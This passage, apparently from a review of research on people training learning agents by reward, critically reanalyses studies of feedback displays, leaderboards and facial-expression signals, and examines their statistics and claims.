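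Of the printed test statistics, only the p values are usable. The t value beside each one should grow with the difference between the groups relative to the spread within them. But the printed t values are the thresholds for significance at the 5 per cent level, so they don't show how strong the effects are. For lines cleared with the performance chart, for instance, the printed t is 1.70, which would correspond to a p of 0.05, while the p value beside it is 0.27.

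These p values come from one-tailed tests, and a two-tailed test would double them. The performance group's increases in time and time steps and the uncertainty group's increase in rewards would still be significant. The performance group's increase in rewards would not, because its p value would rise from the 0.034 given in the conference paper to 0.068. The evidence that the uncertainty chart led to longer training is weak even with one-tailed tests.

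The two charts seem to have engaged people in different ways. The performance group gave more rewards in total, but over so many time steps that it gave only about 30 to 40 per cent as many per step as the control group. The uncertainty group gave roughly 30 to 45 per cent more per step than the control group. These figures are rough because they divide one group mean by another, but they show that longer training and more frequent reward need not go together. The performance chart may be part of the reason, since a trainer who wants to see how high the current bar will go has to keep the game running but may need to do little else.

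Both groups with charts also got through more time steps per minute than the control group, presumably because people sped up the pieces, which would have left less time to judge each placement.

The rate of rewarding fell much more slowly in the uncertainty group than in the other two. After 6,000 time steps, only this group was still giving more reward. The chart therefore delayed the usual decline but didn't prevent it.

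These results may not reflect the typical trainer, because Li and colleagues report means and not medians. The longest training run lasted about 20,000 time steps, while everyone in the control group had stopped by step 2,800. In a group of this size, one person who trains for 20,000 steps raises the mean by over 1,000 steps. The charts may have kept a few people training for very long and had little effect on the rest.

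The exclusions are another source of doubt. The researchers split the 70 recruits evenly into groups of about 23, and each group lost between four and eight people. Some of those excluded had returned under the wrong identity and so trained more than one agent. They had been interested enough to come back, so removing them took out some of the keener trainers.

### Lines cleared

The agents in the performance group cleared 34 per cent more lines than the control agents, and those in the uncertainty group cleared 30 per cent fewer. Neither difference is statistically significant. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, but they write in the abstract that performance increased in response to the performance chart. They make the same claim in the abstract of the conference paper, but add in its conclusion that the change was not significant.

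They had predicted that both charts would improve performance, but the result for the uncertainty chart went the other way. A one-tailed test of that prediction would give a p value of about 0.76. The printed 0.24 must be the probability in the opposite direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.48. The study therefore provides little evidence that the uncertainty chart harmed performance.

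The result doesn't show that the charts had no effect either, because Li and colleagues had only 16 people per group. We estimate from the p value that, if the performance chart really helped as much as it seemed to, a study would need about 250 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant effect with a one-tailed test.

Li and colleagues support their interpretation by pointing out that, throughout training, the performance group's agents did better than the control agents and the uncertainty group's agents did worse. But each test used the same agents as the one before, with at most 200 more time steps of training, so a group that happened to contain a few good agents would have been ahead every time. The researchers also carried an agent's final score into all later averages once its trainer stopped.

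The large amount of extra training achieved little, partly because most of it came after performance had stopped improving. According to Li and colleagues, all the improvement took place in the first 600 time steps. If the agents' linear model had by then learned as much as it could represent, even perfectly accurate rewards would have made little difference.

*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) defines *teaching efficiency* as a robot's performance divided by the number of demonstrations it received. A similar measure here is lines cleared divided by rewards given, with the control group's rewards set at 1. The control group then scores 926.5, the performance group about 730 and the uncertainty group about 165. By this rough measure, both charts made training less efficient, even the one whose group trained the better agents. This matters if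 the trainer's time is scarce, but less if she enjoys training and would happily continue.

### Which boards received reward

The uncertainty group gave many rewards but did not train better agents. To find out why, the researchers looked at the boards on which people had given those rewards. Each board had 46 features, too many to plot at once, so they used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The first direction ran from nearly empty boards to tall ones with many holes. The second ran from n-shaped boards, where the middle columns are highest, to u-shaped ones, where the outer columns are highest. The researchers plotted the boards on these two axes and coloured those where the trainer had given reward.

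For the first 300 time steps, the three groups' plots looked similar. After that, the uncertainty group gave reward on a wider range of boards, including many n-shaped ones, while the performance group concentrated on fairly level boards. Within the uncertainty group, people who concentrated their rewards trained better agents.

Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the uncertainty chart distracted trainers from the game, because trainers gave reward wherever it would lower the bar. In the conference version, they add that rewards on n-shaped boards "intuitively would not benefit learning". This isn't obvious, because an agent that has built a hump in the middle of the board needs to learn how to level it, and punishing the placements that make it worse could help. The researchers had also hoped the chart would encourage trainers to cover a wide range of boards.

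The plots don't show which explanation is right. An agent that plays badly creates more awkward boards, so its trainer has more chances to reward it on them. The wide range of rewards may be a result of poor play rather than its cause. The researchers reply that the difference began early, when agents in all three groups should still have been reaching similar boards. But it appeared only after 300 time steps, halfway through the period in which the agents improved, and their play may already have differed by then.

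The uncertainty group also gave several times as many rewards as the control group, and a larger set of points usually spreads further because it is more likely to include extremes. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of rewards from each group. The plots' two axes also capture only about 55 per cent of the variation between boards.

The two versions of the study also describe the pattern differently. In the introduction to the conference paper, the performance group concentrates its rewards more than the other two groups. In the journal article, the uncertainty group stands out as less selective, particularly compared with the control group. If the control group was also unselective, a wide range of rewards can't by itself explain why the uncertainty group's agents cleared fewer lines.

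### Simulating a distracted trainer

The journal article adds a simulation of how distraction might work. In this model, a trainer who thinks a placement is good or bad rewards it accordingly. If she has no opinion, she presses a key at random with probability ε, just to lower the uncertainty bar, and otherwise does nothing.

The researchers applied the model to the records of the control group, whose trainers had no uncertainty bar to distract them. Wherever a trainer had given no reward, they inserted a random approval or disapproval with probability ε. They tried six values of ε between 0.1 and 0.5, altering each trainer's record ten times per value. They then trained a new TAMER agent on each altered record and measured the agent's average uncertainty and the number of lines it cleared.

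Average uncertainty and final score both generally fell as ε rose. At ε = 0.25 they were close to the real uncertainty group's values, so Li and colleagues suggest that people in that group gave random reward to about a quarter of the placements on which they had no opinion.

No single value of ε fits the whole of training. With ε at 0.25, the simulated uncertainty matches the real group's for the first 400 time steps but is too high afterwards. With ε at 0.5, it fits better after step 400 but is too low before then, and the final agents play much too badly. The researchers suggest that people became more distracted once their agents had stopped improving. This would explain the mismatch, but they proposed it after seeing that a constant ε did not fit.

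Even a perfect fit would not prove that people were distracted. Any reward lowers this measure of uncertainty, and random rewards are bad for learning, so the fall in both numbers was to be expected. The researchers then chose the value of ε that came closest to the real results, so the test could fail only if no single value fit both averages. Other kinds of poor reward might fit them just as well. For example, people may have judged honestly but hurriedly because they had sped up the game.

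The simulation has other weaknesses:

- It treats silence as having no opinion. As other studies have found, many trainers stay silent when they think an action is wrong, so some of the inserted approvals may have gone to placements that the trainer disliked.
- It uses the boards from the original control sessions. In a live session, a random reward would change the agent's next placements and therefore the boards on which the trainer could give reward.
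- The comparison covers uncertainty and lines cleared, but not the number of rewards, which is where the real uncertainty group differed most clearly from the control group.
- The lower score that the simulation is meant to explain may itself be due to chance.

The researchers could have tested for distraction more directly, because they had recorded every board, placement and reward. They could have asked strong Tetris players, or a good Tetris program, to judge the placements independently. If the uncertainty group's rewards had been less accurate than the control group's, especially when the bar showed high uncertainty, that would have been much better evidence of distraction.

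### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues explain this more broadly with a management saying, "you get what you measure". When people see a number, they try to improve it and pay less attention to goals that have no number. They cite work on the metrics companies use for software teams, and believe their study is the first to find evidence of the same effect in people who train agents.

The saying fits the engagement results fairly well. The uncertainty group, whose chart improved with every key press, gave the most rewards, and the performance group, whose chart showed the score, kept the game going for the most time steps. But the researchers compared each group only with the control group, and they report no test of the difference in rewards between the uncertainty and performance groups.

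The other results support the saying less well. It implies that showing trainers the score should improve it, but the improvement was not significant. Uncertainty was lower when trainers could see it, but this measure falls whenever a trainer gives more rewards on more boards, whatever the reason.

Another, simpler explanation for the uncertainty group's extra rewards is that people like to see an effect. The bar dropped as soon as they gave reward, so they may have pressed the keys more often to see it move, without caring much about reducing uncertainty. Adding a group whose chart reacted to every key press in the same way but was labeled "rewards received" could help separate the two explanations. If that group gave just as many rewards, the agent's uncertainty would have had little to do with the extra rewards.

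Competitive people should care more about a score, and Li and colleagues predicted that they would train longer and produce better agents with the performance chart. They predicted the same for empathetic people with the uncertainty chart. Only 38 people, about a dozen per group, answered the personality questionnaire, and competitiveness had no significant relation to anything measured. Li and colleagues read this as further evidence that the chart mattered more than the trainer's personality, but with so few people, a moderate relation could easily go undetected.

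A more striking result was that, contrary to the prediction, more empathetic trainers in the uncertainty group had agents that played worse (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Empathetic trainers may have been troubled by the agent's apparent uncertainty and concentrated on relieving it. But this was one of 24 correlations, and a standard correction for that many tests would require a p value of about 0.002, so the result offers only a reasonable hypothesis for a new study to test.

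The uncertainty formula is flawed because a wrong reward lowers the bar as much as a right one. A designer could instead show the agent's error in predicting the trainer's recent rewards. If the agent predicted 0.3 and she gave −1, the error of 1.3 would raise the bar. The bar would fall only as the agent learned to predict her rewards. But a trainer who approved of everything would still bring the bar down quickly. Li and colleagues planned to try other measures of uncertainty and to let the learning algorithm use them.

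### Later studies of what to show a teacher

Later experiments also show that a display can change how people teach, but their results vary on how much it improves learning. In most of them, people gave demonstrations or preferences instead of live reward. The experiments also tend to fix the length of the session or ask people to be sparing with their input, so they provide little evidence about how long a display keeps someone interested.

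Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, tried a display that tells the teacher what the learner believes. The teacher shows a learner how to sort objects into bins. When she picks up an object, the learner moves towards the bin where it thinks the object belongs, at a speed of

v = v_max × p

where v_max is its top speed and p is the probability it gives to its guess. If it considers three bins equally likely, it moves at a third of its top speed. If it gives one bin a 90 per cent chance, it moves at nine tenths of its top speed. The teacher knows where the object belongs, so she can check the guess as well as the confidence. With Li and colleagues' uncertainty bar, she could see only that the agent was unsure.

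In simulations with idealised teachers, this display led to better choices of examples only when the learner had started with mistaken beliefs that teaching could correct. When the learner lacked a concept it needed and could never master the task, the display helped the teacher notice and stop, whereas teachers without it greatly overestimated what the learner could do. Huang and colleagues then tested the display with 87 people online and, in a second study, with a physical robot that used its gaze as the display. They report that it can improve both the learner's accuracy and the teacher's estimate of what the learner knows. Gaze worked better when people knew in advance what it meant, because some of those who didn't know thought the robot was merely acknowledging them.

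A larger experiment found little benefit from a simple report of success. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle similar to Sudoku. In each of up to 25 rounds, a person showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach. The robot couldn't read the text and learned only from what the tokens had in common or how they differed. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three different shapes taught it that shapes should differ.

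One group of 50 received no feedback from the system after each round. A second learned only whether the robot had picked up anything. A third received feedback based on how well each person's stated intention matched what the robot had learned, as judged by a language model. If someone meant to teach "large" but showed three small tokens, the robot learned "small". This would count as a success in the second group's feedback but a failure in the third's.

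The robots learned an average of 8.88 of 13 possible concepts without this feedback, 9.54 with the simple report and 10.52 with feedback based on the teacher's intention. The simple report was not significantly better than no feedback (p = 0.17), which resembles the result for Li and colleagues' performance chart. The feedback based on intention was clearly better than none (p = 0.003), but its advantage over the simple report was only just significant on a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give a p of about 0.10.

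The people who received feedback on their intentions had the robots that learned the most, but they gave the feedback the lowest rating for helpfulness (1.94 on a five-point scale) and reported the most frustration (4.56 on the same scale). They also felt no better informed about how the robot learned. Richter and colleagues suggest that this feedback helped because it did not include praise when people taught something by accident. Every session ended after at most 25 rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether such frustrated teachers would have continued voluntarily.

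Other studies offer similar evidence of varying strength. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019), the kind of feedback clearly affected how efficiently people taught (p = 0.001), and those who received visual feedback did better than those who received none. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interactive display for comparing whole groups of behaviours instead of pairs. Experts used this display and a pairwise tool for 21 minutes each. All but one gave more preferences with the interactive display, and it produced the better agent in seven of ten sessions. If the two tools were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time, and the researchers claim no statistical significance.

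In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, telling people what the robot had missed barely changed their demonstrations of it. This differs from Huang and colleagues' findings, perhaps because a guess about the next object shows the teacher exactly what to correct, whereas after a general explanation she still has to work out a suitable demonstration.

Any display also has to reflect what the agent has learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, a robot that learned nothing used scripted behaviour or gaze to look as if it was learning, and people still wasted extra effort adjusting their demonstrations to suit it. Dallas and colleagues also conclude that well-timed input from the teacher makes robots learn more efficiently, and that timing matters more than the amount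 of input. That fits the Tetris results, where most of the additional reward came after the agents had stopped improving. The 20 studies came from the reference list of a single article, and the reviewers don't claim to have covered the field.

Researchers still have to separate the effect of the information from the effect of how the teacher receives it. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021) offers a way to do this. People teach a robot arm while receiving the same uncertainty signal on a screen, through an inflatable touch display on the table, or through one wrapped around the robot arm. The researchers then measure how much of the next demonstration covers the part of the task where the robot was uncertain. Unlike a count of rewards, this shows whether people direct their effort to the right place. A later version, *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot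 Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), also counts the fall in the robot's uncertainty as improvement. Li and colleagues' experience suggests testing the robot's performance as well, because its uncertainty could fall without any gain in skill.

All these displays require the teacher to keep watching for gaps in what the learner knows. *EgoAsk* (2026) compares this with having a household robot ask questions during or after an activity. When the robot asked questions, people found it less of a burden to keep track of what it didn't know. But even when the individual questions were clear, people could still be unsure how much more they were supposed to teach.

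## Does competition with other trainers help?

A trainer can see from a chart of lines cleared whether her Tetris agent is improving, but not whether 300 lines is a good result. Ranking her agent against other people's lets her judge that, and may also make her want to win. Li and colleagues tried rankings on Facebook and then, with many more people, in a science museum. In both studies, people who could see their rank gave more reward, though only slightly more in the museum. It is much less clear that they trained better agents.

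### A leaderboard on Facebook

In the Facebook study, 85 people used an app to train Tetris agents with TAMER. Li and colleagues compared four versions of it:

- The control version had the ordinary TAMER screen.
- The performance version added a record of the agent's scores, as in the earlier study of charts.
- The passive social version added a leaderboard, which compared the agent with those of the trainer's Facebook friends and of everyone else using the app.
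- The active social version added Facebook notifications, which reached the trainer while she was away from the app and told her how her agent compared with other people's.

Each version adds one feature to the one before, so the best test of the leaderboard is to compare the passive group with the performance group. Comparing the passive group with the control group would mix the effect of the leaderboard with that of the score display. Comparing the active group with the passive group isolates the effect of the notifications.

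The groups were small. The correlations and p values in the study's first paper imply roughly 19 or 20 people in the passive group and 25 in the active group. That leaves about 40 for the other two groups combined.

Both social groups trained longer and gave reward on more time steps than the other two groups. Li and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which in effect pairs every person in one group with every person in the other and counts how often each group's member has the higher value. They call the results significant, but the two-page paper doesn't give the p values or identify which pairs of groups differed, so it doesn't establish that the leaderboard held people's attention better than the score display alone.

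The agents' performance is also hard to judge. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that it was "much better" with social information, but in their results they say more cautiously that the data suggest an improvement. They plot the averages without a significance test. No group in the plot averages more than 800 lines per game, although the control group in the earlier study averaged 926.5 with no chart or leaderboard. This gap shows how much the average can vary between small groups of trainers for reasons unrelated to what is on the screen. It doesn't mean that leaderboards do harm, because the two studies recruited different people.

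### A few people who kept going

A few very persistent people in the active group could explain why it had a higher mean training time than the passive group but a lower median. Suppose five people in the passive group train for 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 time steps, and five in the active group train for 100, 200, 400, 700 and 6,100. The mean is 500 in the passive group and 1,500 in the active group, but the median is 500 in the passive group and 400 in the active group. If we pick one person from each group at random and count a tie as half a win, the active trainer lasts longer 44 per cent of the time.

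The real training times also varied widely. Li and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100,000 time steps, with each interval representing a tenfold increase.

A higher mean is useful if people all train one shared agent, because the agent benefits from the enthusiast's 6,100 steps as much as from anyone else's. On Facebook each person trained her own agent, so an enthusiast could improve only one of them, and perhaps not by much, since all the improvement in performance in the study of charts came within the first 600 time steps.

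Notifications are meant to bring back people who have stopped training. If they often worked, people who would otherwise have stopped early should have trained for longer, which would tend to raise the median. The median was lower instead, but with about 20 people in one group and 25 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The number of notifications a person received also doesn't show whether competition helped. It had little relation to how long she trained (r = 0.18, p = 0.39) and a moderate relation to the number of time steps on which she gave reward (r = 0.41, p = 0.04). The notifications may have prompted some of that reward, but a trainer who gives a lot of reward may also change her agent's rank more often, which would cause the app to send her more notifications.

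### Looking at the leaderboard

To find out whether people used the leaderboard, Li and colleagues counted how often they moved the mouse pointer over its tabs. More than half did so at least once. The counts were closely related to training time and to the final performance of the agents:

| Relation of pointer movements to | Passive group | Active group |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps trained | r = 0.60 (p ≈ 0.006) | r = 0.89 (p ≈ 0) |
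| Final offline performance | r = 0.72 (p ≈ 0.0004) | r = 0.67 (p ≈ 0.0002) |

These are strong correlations, but they don't show that looking at the leaderboard made anyone train for longer. Someone who keeps the app open for three hours has more chances to move the pointer over a tab than someone who leaves after five minutes, even if neither cares about the ranking. Keen trainers may also train for longer and check the leaderboard more often. Good performance may itself lead people to check the leaderboard, since those whose agents do well have more reason to look at their ranking.

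A few extreme trainers can also produce a high correlation. Suppose two trainers each move the pointer over the tabs once, and two others each do so three times. In each pair, one trains for 100 time steps and the other for 300. The correlation between pointer movements and training time is zero, but adding a fifth trainer who moves the pointer over the tabs 20 times and trains for 6,000 steps raises it to 0.99. The active group had the higher correlation with training time, and its mean and median suggest that it also included a few very persistent trainers.

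Dividing each person's pointer movements by their training time would remove the simplest of these problems. A further analysis could test whether people who check the leaderboard often in their first ten minutes train for longer afterwards, but keenness could still cause both. Comparing whole groups gives better evidence, provided that people were randomly assigned to the versions they saw.

### Did the notifications improve the agents?

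Li and colleagues published three papers on these 85 people, and their conclusions about notifications changed. In the May 2014 paper, they report that the notifications increased training time but, to their surprise, did not further improve performance. In *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback*, published that October, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) came to the same conclusion and suggested that this might be because some trainers had taught their agents a more complex behaviour, suited to a different measure of success. In their 2017 journal article, Li and colleagues write that the notifications did improve the agents' learning.

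All three papers report the same number of participants, so the change seems to come from the analysis rather than from new data. The 2017 article adds an analysis of how well the agents do under a scoring rule that their trainers might have been trying to optimise. Agents did better by that rule when their trainers had responded to the leaderboard and notifications, and the notifications kept people training towards a higher score.

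In Tetris, the obvious alternative to counting lines is the game's own score, which usually gives many more points for clearing several lines at once. In Nintendo's classic version, clearing one line at the lowest level earns 40 points and clearing four together earns 1,200. At that level, an agent that clears 100 lines one at a time scores 4,000, while an agent that clears 40 lines four at a time scores 12,000.

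To clear four lines at once, an agent has to build up the stack, leave one column open and wait for a long piece, and the game may end before that piece arrives. A trainer who rewards this strategy could therefore produce an agent that clears fewer lines but scores more points. The leaderboard showed both performance and score, so some trainers may well have aimed for points, although the researchers measured lines cleared.

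This explanation makes the papers compatible, but the evidence for notifications still isn't strong. The researchers proposed a different measure after the first showed no improvement, then tested the idea on the same people. With several possible measures and small groups, one measure may favour the active group by chance. A new study with a measure chosen in advance would be a better test.

The improvement may also be small. In a prepublication version of the article's abstract, Li and colleagues followed the claim that notifications improve learning with the words "though the effect is minor", but put a percent sign before those words. In LaTeX, a typesetting system for scientific papers, a percent sign keeps the rest of the line out of the printed text. The published abstract makes the same claim without the qualification. We can't tell whether they removed it because the analysis had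 changed or to shorten the abstract, but a small effect would fit their earlier finding of no further improvement.

The published abstract of *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* says that notifications lead "more subjects" to train for longer. An earlier wording says only that they increase the time trainers spend. Since the median training time was lower with notifications, "more subjects" can't mean most of them. It could mean that more people trained beyond some high threshold, as in the invented example, where two of the five active trainers trained for at least 700 steps but only one of the passive trainers did.

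### Families in a science museum

A study with about 20 people per group can detect only large effects, so Li and colleagues next recruited visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) describes 561 trainers aged 6 to 72, of whom 352 were children. The trainers pressed keys to reward or punish an agent learning to play Infinite Mario, a version of the *Super Mario* video game that researchers use to test learning programs.

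Visitors trained at the same time in the same room, usually alongside family or close friends. In the competitive version, the agent showed each trainer the other group members' ranks and scores. In the control version, each trainer saw only her own agent's past and present performance. The control group corresponds to the performance group on Facebook, and the comparison tests what a ranking adds to a score display.

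The researchers also asked some visitors to train with facial expressions as well as the keys, although the agent learned only from the keys. This gave them four groups and two separate comparisons of people with and without competition. The last column of the table converts each r into the chance that a randomly chosen trainer with competition came out ahead of one without it, where 50 per cent means no difference. The conversion assumes that the groups were of equal size.

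| Outcome | Instructions | p | r | Chance that the competitive trainer is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps with reward | Keys only | 0.05 | 0.10 | 56% |
| Time steps with reward | Keys and facial expressions | 0.15 | 0.06 | 53% |
| Agent's final score | Keys only | 0.30 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Agent's final score | Keys and facial expressions | 0.21 | 0.05 | 53% |

All four differences favour competition, but they are small. The p values also appear to come from one-tailed tests. If the four groups were about equal in size, each comparison involved about 280 people, and an r of 0.10 corresponds to a one-tailed p of 0.05 or a two-tailed p of about 0.10.

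The two comparisons of reward involve different people, so we can combine them with a standard method, which gives a one-tailed p of about 0.03 and a two-tailed p of about 0.06. That is reasonable evidence that competition slightly increased the amount of reward. Combining the two comparisons of performance in the same way gives a one-tailed p of about 0.17, which is weak evidence that competition improved performance. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that competition can motivate people to train better agents.

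With 280 people, the range of plausible effects is fairly narrow. For performance in the keys-only comparison, r is plausibly between about −0.08 and 0.16, so a medium-sized effect of 0.3 is unlikely in this setting. The Facebook study was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

This calculation treats every visitor as independent, but members of the same family are not. A child may train for longer because her brother is still playing, and the competitive version makes such influence more likely. If groups had four members and their results were correlated at 0.2, the 280 people would provide about as much information as 175 independent ones. The range would then be wider but still not reach 0.3.

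In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) again present the museum data as evidence that competition helps, and they report that it helped the best trainers most. This could be true even though the overall difference was not significant, because a test of whole groups can miss a benefit that only a few people receive. But the 2015 paper reports that competition improved the median score more than the mean, and a benefit for the best trainers should mainly raise the mean. The best trainers in each group are also few, so their results depend more on chance.

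### Why the museum effect was smaller

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, write that competitive information can "greatly affect" engagement. That describes the Facebook results better than the museum results. The difference may be partly statistical. With about 40 people in a comparison, an effect has to reach an r of roughly 0.26 to be significant, even on a one-tailed test. Any significant effect found in a study of that size will therefore look fairly large, even if the true effect is small. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an r of 0.10 on a one-tailed test would require over 600 people.

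The museum and Facebook settings also differed. People who train next to each other can see each other's screens or ask about scores, so families in the museum's control group may have competed even without the ranking. If so, the measured effect of the ranking would be smaller than its effect on people who train alone. Museum visitors also had other exhibits to see, whereas Facebook trainers could return to the app and receive notifications between sessions. The effect on training time in the Facebook study might depend on people being able to come back.

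Familiar opponents don't seem to have made up for this. If people mainly care about beating those they know, competition within families should have had a larger effect than a leaderboard that included strangers. The studies also used different games and very different age groups, so it is difficult to say more.

### People at the bottom of the ranking

A leaderboard might encourage people near the top and discourage everyone else. In a family of four, for example, the person in last place may be a six-year-old competing against her parents. Li and colleagues report that the effects on performance in the museum differed between children and adults and between males and females, so the ranking could have discouraged some people even though its average effect was small.

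The Facebook results could be explained by notifications encouraging a few people and discouraging more. A casual trainer might give up when told she has fallen behind, which would lower the median, while two enthusiasts in a close contest for first place might keep going for hours, which would raise the mean. Chance could also have produced this pattern, and none of the three papers' main comparisons separates people by rank.

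Comparing high-ranked and low-ranked trainers wouldn't show whether low ranks discourage people. Those who train for only a few minutes usually have worse agents, so they would be near the bottom even if the leaderboard had no effect on them. A better experiment would randomly assign trainers to see either the whole ranking or only the people just above and below them. If low ranks discourage people, trainers with poor agents should train for longer when they see only their near neighbours.

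A ranking also won't motivate trainers for long unless more effort can improve their position. If a Tetris agent stops improving after 600 time steps, a trainer in twelfth place can work for another hour without moving up. She would reasonably conclude that her rewards no longer make a difference, which is one of the reasons trainers stop. A leaderboard that ranked people by recent improvement would give beginners more chances to do well, but it would penalise someone whose agent was already good.

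### Whose goal does the leaderboard measure?

A leaderboard can rank agents only if they are all scored on the same measure. Many tasks that call for human reward have no such measure. Cobot's users, for example, wanted different things from it, so there would have been no sensible way to decide whose Cobot was best.

Tetris and Infinite Mario are unusual because the computer can calculate a score. That makes them convenient for testing a leaderboard, but an agent could also learn from the score directly. To rank trainers of a household robot, a designer would have to choose something measurable, such as how many dishes the robot puts away in ten minutes. A trainer who cares more about not breaking dishes might then start to reward speed because it determines her rank.

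How competition affects the accuracy of reward depends on what the ranking measures. In Li and colleagues' study of charts, even careless rewards lowered the uncertainty bar. A ranking by the agent's score doesn't have this weakness, since careless rewards make the agent play worse and lower its rank. A ranking by the number of rewards given would have it, and would probably do more harm than the uncertainty bar because people would compete to press the keys most often.

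Even a score that people can raise only through effort may measure something too narrow. Schofield (2016) reports an experiment in which people did mental exercises on a computer for six weeks, with one of three incentives or with none. All three incentives roughly doubled the number of exercises people completed, and people also got better at the exercises. But they showed no general improvement on a separate set of cognitive tests. Trainers could likewise raise an agent's position on a leaderboard without making it better at the task they care about, so researchers should also test the agent on a measure that the leaderboard doesn't show.

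It is unclear whether line counts or scores better reflected what trainers in the Facebook study were trying to teach. Trainers may have wanted points from the start, in which case counting lines underestimated how well they had taught their agents. Or they may have first wanted long, tidy games and switched to pursuing points because the leaderboard displayed a score. Asking trainers what they were trying to teach, before and after they saw the ranking, would distinguish these possibilities.

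### Does the effect last?

The effect of a ranking may wear off as its novelty fades or the order stops changing. The museum study can't show this, because each person trained during a single visit. Cobot's designers thought loss of novelty was one reason its users gave less and less reward over five months.

Schofield's experiment provides some indirect evidence that the effects of social incentives can last. After the incentives ended, people who had received an altruistic incentive, or one that combined cooperation and competition between partners, kept up the exercises better than the others did. Partners also tended to do similar amounts of exercise, so when one keeps going or stops, the other may do the same.

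However, mental exercises are supposed to benefit the person who does them, while training an agent mainly benefits the agent. Partners who know about each other's efforts also differ from strangers on a long leaderboard. The result is still a reason to test small groups of trainers over several weeks, and to keep measuring after the leaderboard is removed. If people stopped training as soon as it was removed, it would have to be permanent.

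*RoboCrowd* (2024) shows how a designer might avoid relying on the same people for so long. Mirchandani and colleagues placed a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and invited passers-by to control it, so that their demonstrations could train other robots. The researchers offered physical rewards, a leaderboard and tasks that were interesting in themselves. Over 200 people volunteered and provided more than 800 episodes of interaction, or about four each.

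Because the café offered all three incentives, the turnout doesn't show how much the leaderboard contributed. It does suggest that many short contributions can replace a few long ones when everyone's data is pooled. A ranking then only has to interest each person for a few minutes. This works less well when an agent has to learn one person's preferences, since nobody else can take over when that person loses interest.

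## Can an agent learn with less effort from the trainer?

If an agent has to learn one person's preferences, other people's contributions can't replace hers, but a designer can try to reduce her work. She has to spend time at the screen, send signals, and watch the agent closely enough to judge it. The agent could save her some of this work by reading reactions she has anyway, learning to predict her rewards and continuing without her, calling her only when it needs help, or accepting messages that convey more than "good" or "bad".

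### Reading the trainer's face

A trainer who has stopped pressing keys may still smile when the agent does well. Li and colleagues wanted to find out what an agent could learn from such expressions, so in their museum study they put a camera on each screen and filmed people's faces while they trained the Infinite Mario agent by pressing keys.

The researchers extracted the video from one second before each key press to one second after. They trained a neural network to predict from the trainer's face alone whether the trainer had approved or disapproved, and tested it on people who were not in its training data. There were 107,395 approvals and 99,702 disapprovals, so guessing would be right about half the time.

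| Instructions | Saw a ranking | Approvals recognised | Disapprovals recognised | All key presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | No | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Keys and facial expressions | No | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Keys only | Yes | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Keys and facial expressions | Yes | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Faces therefore carry some information about reward, and they were easier to read when trainers competed than when trainers were told to use their facial expressions. Trainers who saw a ranking also moved their faces more. But the baseline figures suggest that the researchers trained a separate network for each group. If so, the networks for the competitive groups were also trained on data from more people (135 and 154, against 109 and 100).

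The formula for progress per response that follows from Loftin's model implies that an agent learns over three times as much from a signal that is 78 per cent accurate as from one that is 66 per cent accurate. This assumes that the key presses are correct and that the network's errors are independent.

Li and colleagues tested learning only by replaying the recorded training runs, with the network's guess in place of every key press. In three of the four groups, the resulting agents did little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, where the network was most accurate, the agents' score reached about 10. Perfect guesses would have raised it to about 20, in a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level.

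Even this result depends on the keys, because each key press marked the moment when the network should analyze the face. In a live session, an agent would also have to decide whether a smile had anything to do with Mario, which the researchers give as one reason for not testing the method live. They discarded the videos of 31 people because of problems such as covered faces, talking and chewing gum, which are all common outside a study. The clips also come only from moments when the trainer was still giving reward, so they don't show her face after she has lost interest, when the method would be most useful.

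Asking people to make clearer facial expressions may help the network, but it also gives them more to do. In a short paper on the same study, Li and colleagues report that telling trainers to use facial expressions had a negative effect on training by women and girls, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008). They looked at several subgroups, so this result needs confirmation, but it is a reason not to assume that posing a smile takes no effort.

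### Reactions from people who aren't teaching

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did not ask people to press keys or to teach the agent. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car, and the viewers' pay depended on its total. The researchers told the viewers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

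A neural network then learned to use a few moments of facial and head movement to estimate which of the three point values the taxi had just received. Its input didn't include the taxi or the grid, so in principle another agent could use the network for a different task.

An agent that doesn't know what the objects are worth can use these estimates to find out. There are six ways to assign three values to three kinds of object, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. Suppose it drives into a blue object and the viewer smiles. From her face, the network gives a 70 per cent chance to +6, 20 per cent to −1 and 10 per cent to −5. The agent now believes with a probability of 0.7 that blue objects are worth 6 points. If the same thing happens again, the probability rises to

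0.7² / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.91

and the agent starts looking for blue objects.

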